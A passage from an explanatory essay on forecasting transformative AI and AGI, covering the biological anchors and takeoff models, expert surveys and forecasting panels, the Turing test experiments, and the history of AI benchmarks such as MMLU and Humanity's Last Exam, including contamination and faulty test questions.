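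That rate is faster than the one Cotra used. She slowed it down because researchers can directly optimise for a narrow benchmark, while nobody could optimise for a transformative task that no model had yet done. The concern was reasonable, but the adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction. Over 20 years, a gain of 30% a year makes algorithms about 190 times as efficient, compared with 33,000 times if the compute needed halves every 16 months and 3.5 billion times if efficiency triples every year. Cotra's estimate of progress would therefore have been far too low even if she had used the study's result unchanged.

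Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

Cotra also capped how much she assumed algorithms could improve by 2100, at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold depending on the anchor. The cap for the medium-horizon anchor was a thousandfold. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would reach that cap in a little over six years.

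### How fast algorithms improve now

The corrected figure is very uncertain. In 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. The published estimates it collects mostly fall between 3-fold and 20-fold, but their error bars are much wider than that range. One of the simpler comparisons is between OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which used the same amount of training computation. The newer model does much better on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Along with the scores of other GPT models, this suggests a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

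If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute will grow by twelve orders of magnitude in about 14, 8 or 5 years at Epoch's low, middle and high rates of algorithmic progress. If the highest rate had applied since 2020, effective compute would have passed the medium-horizon anchor in 2025. Since no transformative model appeared, either that rate is too high or the anchor is too low.

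It is also unclear what these estimates measure. Epoch AI thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which is why it prefers the term "software progress". Another part may depend on the size of the training run. Epoch describes experiments from a paper called *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network called an LSTM. With 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage is over 20,000 times, and most of it comes from just two changes in how developers build and train models. (The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so the last figure could be far off.)

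If this is right, we can't treat growth in computation and algorithmic progress as separate factors, the way Cotra and the division above do. Larger training runs would make the same algorithms look better, so a slowdown in spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

Close agreement between estimates isn't very reassuring either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three well-known figures, all about 3-fold to 4-fold a year, describe quite different things.

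### Davidson's model of gradual automation

Cotra's calculation has a single endpoint and doesn't account for AI helping to reach it. Tom Davidson added intermediate stages and AI's contribution to its own progress in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI could "readily" do a task if organisations could profitably hand it over after no more than a year of adjustments. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, after another two to get from 1% to 20%.

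At 2.5-fold growth a year, four orders of magnitude take ten years. Davidson expected growth to speed up because useful AI attracts investment and does part of the research on chips and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he thought the last stage would take about three years with this feedback.

Davidson's original settings put full automation at around 2040, assuming it takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox's report card, *Takeoff speeds update*, makes two changes. The first raises the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to Epoch's figure of about 12-fold, slightly above the one Alexander uses. This change alone brings full automation forward only to late 2034.

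The second change is to the endpoint. Crox supposes that the best AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and estimates their effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. If going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than Davidson assumed. With both changes, the model gives a date of late 2028. Crox then allows for slower growth and uncertainty about the inputs, and gets a mean of 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

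About half of the shift to 2030 comes from the lower endpoint, so Alexander is too generous to the original model when he attributes the date to corrected growth rates. Crox admits that the 2.5% starting point is hard to ground in data. The gap of six orders of magnitude matters more, and it is Davidson's guess. In Crox's conservative scenario, a gap of eight orders and a starting point of 1% raise the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP. The aggressive scenario had AI able to do every task by the end of 2026, which was clearly too early.

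One big advantage of Davidson's approach over Cotra's is that researchers can check its predicted curve along the way, because AI should be able to do 5%, 10% and 20% of tasks before it can do 100%. But they would have to measure the share of tasks AI can do, which is itself difficult.

### Three critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. He didn't think we could infer how much computation an AI developer would need from the amount used by brains or evolution, because the amount needed depends on what the developer knows. *Bio Anchors*, an archive of Alexander's posts, includes an example about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Having 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power would hardly make up for having only the techniques of 2006 when trying to play Go at a professional level. Yudkowsky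 expected new ideas to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, probably well before 2050.

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how developers would build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him but defends the method as a way to put bounds on when transformative AI will arrive. In his view, training one huge model with known methods is a brute-force route, and something better may well come first.

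This defence is fair, but it means the median shouldn't be read as a best guess for when transformative AI will arrive. Yudkowsky's suspicion that 2050 was too late looks right so far. His reason looks weaker, because Alexander found no new paradigm as of February 2026. The biggest change Alexander identified was the arrival in 2024 of models that do more computation while answering. But if two changes account for most of the gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer, a few big ideas can be responsible for much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress.

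The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that Moore's law (the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips) would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers can eventually afford even the amount in the evolution anchor. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that calculating when the trend will reach a given level is still useful.

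Hardware prices have mattered less than either of them might have expected. By Crox's figures, chips give 35% to 60% more computation per dollar each year, which accounts for between an eighth and a fifth of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from better algorithms and from spending, which can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. *Takeoff speeds update* predicts that soon after 2030, developers would need close to $1 trillion to build and run the next generation of models. If AI has not become transformative by then, nostalgebraist's objection will be stronger, because progress will depend more on cheaper chips and better algorithms.

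In passing, nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers, a criticism that turned out to be the more important one.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it uses wide distributions for the training compute needed but fixed values for how fast the price of compute falls and algorithms improve. Writing two years after Cotra and with more data, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

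Cotra had partly anticipated this by publishing conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the three versions, which give transformative AI by 2036 a probability of 2% (conservative), 18% (best guess) and 45% (aggressive). But readers who looked only at the best guess did not see this disagreement. Epoch's current estimate strongly supports Hobbhahn, since even the bottom of its 80% range, 2-fold a year, is well above the rate Cotra used. A distribution wide enough to include today's estimates would have given a much higher chance of transformative AI before 2030.

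### The endpoint is still untested

With better growth rates, we can better predict when AI will reach 10³¹ or 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, but not whether a model trained with that much effective compute will be transformative. So far, we only have evidence about the bottom of the range. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Crox's estimate for late 2024 is equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. AI has therefore passed the median of the lifetime anchor without transforming the economy. This hardly changes Cotra's forecast, because she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. The short-horizon anchor is a more interesting test, and on recent trends AI should reach it around 2028.

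Alexander thinks we can already rule out the short horizon, because by early 2026 AI could complete tasks several hours long, by METR's measurements, but had not become transformative. But Cotra's horizon refers to the feedback a model needs during training, not the length of the tasks it can complete. Her short-horizon hypothesis allows a model to learn from short examples and then do long tasks. Language models learned mostly by predicting the next word, and they can now work for hours. If anything, that makes short horizons more plausible, although developers have also trained recent models on longer tasks.

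Alexander also compares Cotra's median with current forecasts of AGI, which most people define by what AI can do. Cotra forecast transformative AI, which by her definition must make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. AI could match people at nearly all cognitive work in the early 2030s and still take many years to have that effect if factories, regulation or slow adoption hold it back. The corrected calculation would then be about right for AGI, and Cotra's original date of around 2050 could still be right for transformative AI.

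## Asking experts how far the field has come

Another approach is to ask AI researchers, who may have a sense of the remaining distance that a count of operations doesn't capture. The most direct attempt was an informal poll by Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued with Moravec about hardware. Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference in his old area, the use of probability in AI, which made him wonder how far the area had come in 20 years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that it had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities. A few others at the conference with 20 years' experience roughly agreed, and they hadn't noticed progress speeding up.

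### From a fraction to a date

To turn such an answer into a date, Hanson assumed that progress would continue at the same rate:

total years = 20 ÷ fraction of the distance covered in 20 years

If a field has come 10% of the way to human-level AI in 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years at the same pace, or 400 if it has come only 5%. Twenty of those years have passed, so 180 to 380 remain. Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go", and perhaps many centuries.

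He kept collecting answers until 2017. He asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can define a field in which progress has been great. The answers varied enormously:

| Researcher and field | Asked in | Covered in 20 years | Human level at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | 2013 | already past human level | before 1993 |
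| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | after 3994 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates all of the roughly 15 answers in this way and gets a median of 372 years from 2020. It assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Human-level AI could arrive sooner than that if a few subfields are enough, or later if an essential one doesn't exist yet.

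The assumption of a constant pace is harder to accept. Of the nine people whose views on the pace Hanson recorded, four thought progress was accelerating. Computers were also improving quickly during the years they were judging. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years and by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ in 372 years. Getting from the largest training runs of 2020 to Cotra's evolution anchor takes a factor of only 10¹⁸. Unless faster computers contributed almost nothing to AI, continuing at "the same pace" would require an implausible amount of computation.

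The formula also treats every percentage point as equally hard. Suppose a field's abilities double every four years and now stand at 5% of human level. The field would reach human level after a little over four more doublings, or about 17 years, but Hanson's formula gives 380 years. Experts also can't say what fraction of the necessary progress a field has made without knowing how much is needed in total. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that we don't have a good sense of how much research human-level AI still needs.

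Language is the clearest test so far of these estimates. Cardie's answer implied that, at a steady pace, human-level language processing was 80 years away, but GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test only 12 years later. Conversation is only part of language, but progress was plainly not steady.

A larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 included a version of Hanson's question. By AI Impacts' calculation, the answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure. Experience explains part of the difference. Answers from researchers with less than 10 years in their field implied 24 years, those from researchers with at least 10 years implied 86, and those from researchers with at least 20 years implied 142, though only eight people were in this last group. If progress has sped up, researchers with long careers are averaging in decades of slower progress, and the newcomers'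 rate is the better guide to the near future.

### Asking for the date itself

That 2016 survey was the first of three in which Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues mainly asked researchers for dates. The central question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents, chosen at random, instead estimated when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the other two.

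| Survey | Invited | Replies | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | authors at two leading conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | half the authors at the same two | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | authors at six leading venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and the dates in the table are where the average reaches 50%. (The curves cover only the future, so the surveys can't register that AI has already done something.)

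A poll like this can cover abilities that no test measures well. Grace's team asked about surgery, retail sales, bestselling novels and folding laundry, and about human work as a whole. Researchers also know things about their field that don't show up in published scores.

Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI were stable for years. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists, and a late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave a 50% chance by 2060. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave an earlier median date, between 2040 and 2050, but they were asked about a machine that only had to do most professions as well as a typical person.

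In the fourteen months between the last two Grace surveys, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 38 years to 24. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that a group's forecast can move simply because different people are answering. That probably doesn't explain this drop, because respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same dates as everyone else in 2023. Researchers seem to have changed their minds, which is reasonable after a surprise, but it means the earlier consensus rested on a poor idea of how fast AI would improve.

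Most of the people invited didn't reply. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias, although people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Few respondents were enthusiasts for the subject, and just 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach human level. Where people grew up may matter more than their standing in the field, since neither citations nor seniority predicted the answers in 2016. That year, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those with North American degrees expected it in 74.

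### Why similar questions gave dates decades apart

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Yet in all three surveys, the forecast date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain this gap, because the later questionnaires included instructions for both groups to consider only what would be feasible.

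Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to differences in the questionnaires. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation that would be among the last to go, before they estimated a date for all jobs. The second difference seems the likelier explanation, because someone who has just thought of a very hard job to automate will probably base their date for all jobs on it, while "every task" doesn't bring such a specific example to mind.

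Respondents often thought of jobs close to their own. In 2023, the most common category of answer was computer and mathematical occupations. In 2016, respondents with North American degrees estimated that AI research would be automated in 124 years, 50 years after machines were expected to do every task, including AI research.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers implied that machines able to do every task were 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34 years. The team had no evidence that either wording was more accurate, so it combined the answers. The headline date of 2047 therefore falls between about 2040 and 2057.

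Hanson cites this sensitivity to wording as a reason not to believe researchers who give 50-year timescales. He adds that people are overconfident about abstract, distant things. His own question is at least about years the researchers have lived through, though they still have to guess where the endpoint is.

### Checking the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) checked them in February 2023, counting a task as achieved if a developer had publicly shown AI doing it. He judged that AI had achieved 10, while the respondents' probabilities implied about 9 by then.

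The median forecast dates for eight milestones had already passed, and AI had reached four of them: winning at poker, sorting long lists of numbers, grouping unfamiliar objects in pictures and answering simple factual questions. It had not reached the other four: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play and folding laundry. AI reached six other milestones earlier than forecast. For example, the median forecast for writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions was 10 years, and each took less than seven. AI was therefore ahead of the forecasts in text and coding but behind in games and robotics.

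Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which he considers fairly good. They would have done worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times as near. But a forecaster who somehow knew that 10 of the 32 would happen, and gave each of them a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. So the respondents were good at judging how much would happen and less good at judging what. (The score is a little harsh on them, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down. A milestone with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%.)

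The forecasts for mathematics look much further off. The 2016 respondents' median forecasts were 34 years for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest, and 43 years for it to routinely prove publishable theorems. Nine years later, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Superforecasters didn't expect that either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which also covered training costs, they gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups also underestimated AI's exam scores. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which included subjects such as climate technology, individuals did no better than a simple rule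 that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat that rule.

This supports polling many people, but it gives little reason to trust any of them on AGI. The institute found no relation between a person's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so we can't use the track record to decide whose long-term forecasts to prefer.

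It is also unclear how much expertise helps. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded in 2012 that experts' past predictions of human-level AI were indistinguishable from non-experts' predictions. Grace later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, since their dataset didn't record who was an expert. Walsh's survey did find a difference. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the non-experts' median as 2039, more than 20 years before the experts'. It is too early to say which group's forecast was more accurate.

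### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their track records are therefore mostly in geopolitics.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.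 The experts' forecast places the middle 50% of the probability between 2039 and 2065.

These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

Asking people to predict how a panel will judge progress can also cause confusion. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the average answers as the probability of each scenario, including 23% for rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario is different from the probability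 of that scenario. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute has since revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced it.

The panel's short-term forecasts have been too cautious, at least in coding. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. By May 2026, AI could also handle software tasks nearly as long as the panel had expected for the end of that year.

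The 2026 definition of AGI leaves out physical work. In the 2016 survey, forecasts about robots were among those that proved too early, while those about text, code and mathematics tended to be too late. If the panel is making the same kind of error, AI will meet this definition before 2050.

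## Tests treated as the finish line: from chess to Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers can choose a task that seems to require general intelligence and wait for a machine to do it, instead of asking experts how far AI has come. Chess was an early favourite. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

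In another paper that year, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that they also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". But when the chess deadline came in 1968, the best programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline.

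### Why winning at chess proved so little

Deep Blue could only play chess. Early AI researchers had expected a chess machine to need something like human judgement, because the computers of the 1950s were far too slow to check every line of play. According to the Computer History Museum, Simon and Newell therefore proposed using heuristics, the rules of thumb that let people ignore most possible moves.

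Faster computers made judgement less necessary. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead (three for each side) means checking 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. At 1,000 positions a second, that takes three weeks. Deep Blue checked about 200 million a second and would have needed nine seconds. (It also skipped many pointless lines, so it could look further ahead than this.)

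John McCarthy liked to compare chess to the fruit flies that geneticists study, and said that it requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others" (quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*). Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) likewise distinguishes the tasks AI systems perform from the functions an intelligent system needs, such as recognising things and acquiring knowledge. A person who masters chess uses many of those functions, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could master it with very few.

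### Turing's prediction and the 2025 experiment

Turing's test looks harder to pass with a specialised program, because the judge can ask about anything. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of about 10⁹ bits would imitate people so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from human after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these numbers are part of a forecast, not the test itself, although people often treat them as the pass mark. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing thought a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance in a test with no questions barred.

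Turing's 1950 forecast came true around 2023, at least on a loose reading. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, and correctly guessed which it was in 68% of games. But they had less time than Turing allowed and could not question a human alongside the machine.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the standard version of the test. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The 284 participants (126 psychology students and 158 online workers) took turns as judge and human witness, and Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. They told some models only to convince the judge, and gave others the added persona of an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and usually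 answers in fewer than five words. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent.

| AI system | Students who took it for the human | Online workers who did | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
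| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who guesses will choose the AI half the time, so GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed more human than the actual people. Even without it, judges picked the right witness in only 64% of games, which is within Turing's 70%. They were right about ELIZA 77% of the time. If a chatbot from the 1960s comes within seven points of the predicted level, reaching that level can't be strong evidence of intelligence. (Some judges chose ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic.)

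Few people took the result to mean that human-level AI had arrived, and the transcripts help explain why. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model had to hide much of what it knew. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence. They reject the idea that the models won only through simple tricks, since each had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

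Longer conversations are harder for the models. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a replication with 15-minute games, which some models still passed, though by a narrower margin. It also describes another three-player experiment that had the opposite result. Kurzweil's bet that a machine will pass by 2029 requires two-hour interviews, so the 2025 experiment doesn't settle it.

### Exams for language models

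In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that a chatbot couldn't pass by changing the subject. It used Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Levesque thought that answering reliably would take common sense, but the test proved easier to pass without it than he expected. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 similar problems and trained a language model on them. The model scored 90% on the original schemas, but on new problems filtered to remove giveaway word associations, the best model scored 79% and people 94%.

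By then, researchers were combining many such tasks into exams. GLUE (2018) has nine, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE (2019) has eight harder ones, including Winograd schemas. MMLU (2020) covers 57 subjects, from school level to professional law and medicine. GPQA (2023) consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search.

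| Exam | Best score at launch | Human baseline | AI passed the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, 2018 | 70 | 87 | 2019 |
| SuperGLUE, 2019 | 71 | 90 | 2021 |
| MMLU, 2020 | 44% | 90% | 2023 |
| GPQA, 2023 | 39% | 65% | 2024 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | under 10% | none | |

The human baselines represent very different groups of people. GLUE and SuperGLUE used online workers with brief training, while GPQA used scientists who had or were pursuing a PhD in the subject. The MMLU figure is an estimate of how specialists in each subject would score. Online workers without special knowledge scored only 34.5% on MMLU, so GPT-3 had already beaten that baseline when the exam appeared.

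The top scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE stopped at around 91. On MMLU, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the practical ceiling on MMLU at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped create Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a much harder replacement. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. One question is how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. Another is which syllables are closed in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, according to recent research on its pronunciation.

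The organisers tried every question on several leading models and rejected any the models could answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper introducing the exam, reports initial scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for OpenAI's o1, and acknowledges that these are low partly by design. Any exam built this way will start with scores near zero, however capable the current models are.

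HLE also has no human baseline, and a useful one is hard to imagine. Each contributor could answer their own question, but hardly anybody knows both hummingbird anatomy and Hebrew phonology, so any single person would probably score far below the best models. A perfect score would match a thousand specialists each answering in their own field.

By November 2026, the top score on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard run by Scale Labs, one of the exam's creators, was 54.8%. The creators have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on it with 68%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. It scored 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions, so many of the questions it missed seem to test obscure facts. Most people don't know those facts either, which makes these questions an odd measure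 of the remaining gap to human level.

Despite the exam's name, its creators never presented it as a finish line for AI in general. Their paper states that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently.

### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model had scored 6.9% on MATH. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the problems to people, a PhD student who didn't especially like maths got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

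The forecasters, recruited through the platform Hypermind, predicted 12.7% on MATH by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, close to the 52% they had predicted for 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and models reached 67.5%. Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Steinhardt said he had expected even slower progress. The forecasts were much closer on the contest's two vision benchmarks. Models did slightly better than predicted at recognising actions in videos and slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool them.

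The size of the forecasting error on MATH was partly luck. Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high.

Some forecasts improved after this surprise. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both were near the middle of the ranges Steinhardt had forecast a year earlier. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. In the first round of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, even though Minerva had already scored 50%. Steinhardt thinks they hadn't taken Minerva into account.

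The contest's forecasts covered well-defined tests and extended no more than four years ahead. Forecasting human-level AI from exam scores also requires inferring ability from those scores, and the contest couldn't test that inference.

### How a score can rise without the ability

Models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which can include the questions and answers of published exams. This is called contamination. On SWE-bench, where AI fixes real software bugs, models can often name the faulty file after reading only a description of the bug. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that models do this far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others, which suggests that they remember the benchmark's projects. HLE's creators keep some questions private to check whether models do better on the public ones.

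Models can also use shortcuts to score well. One of GLUE's tasks asks whether a second sentence follows from a first. In 2018, researchers found that a simple program could answer correctly about half the time without seeing the first sentence, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. The question writers had left clues, such as words like "nobody" in sentences that contradicted the first. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues wrote new examples to catch another shortcut. BERT, a model that did well on the original task, usually answered that "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" implies "The lawyer thanked the judge", apparently because the two sentences share so many words.

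Developers may train towards a test without seeing its questions. Part of the rise in MATH scores in 2023 came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write solutions one step per line. The format was meant to make the steps easier to check, not to teach new skills, but Steinhardt guesses that the training added about 8 percentage points. Allowing the model to run code raised the score to 84.3%, but that result didn't count because the contest banned calculators.

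Faulty questions usually have the opposite effect, making AI look further from human level than it is. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed questions, official solutions and the models' answers. After they repaired or removed flawed questions, GPT-5.6's score on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model had seemed to fail most advanced physics problems, but the corrected score suggests that the test is nearly saturated.

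HLE's way of choosing questions makes such errors more likely. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. If 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer that no model would give, all of them would pass the difficulty check and make up 27% of the questions left. Expert reviewers would then have to catch them.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds this pattern in a set of questions about images. At most three of ten people gave the official answer on 13% of all the questions, but on 53% of the questions that every model failed. Selecting hard questions doesn't always cause this problem. Another image benchmark, AdVQA, kept questions because they fooled models, yet a smaller share of its answers were disputed.

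Faulty test questions affect models' rankings less than their scores. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 125 medical exam questions as faulty. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that researchers examined 69 disputed MMLU questions and found that the official answer was wrong in 63 of them. In 61 cases, the answer that the models agreed on was right, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer.

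### Gains on fresh questions

Contamination can't explain most of the progress, because models have also improved on questions that nobody had published. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,000 new grade-school maths problems to match those in GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well as on the old ones.

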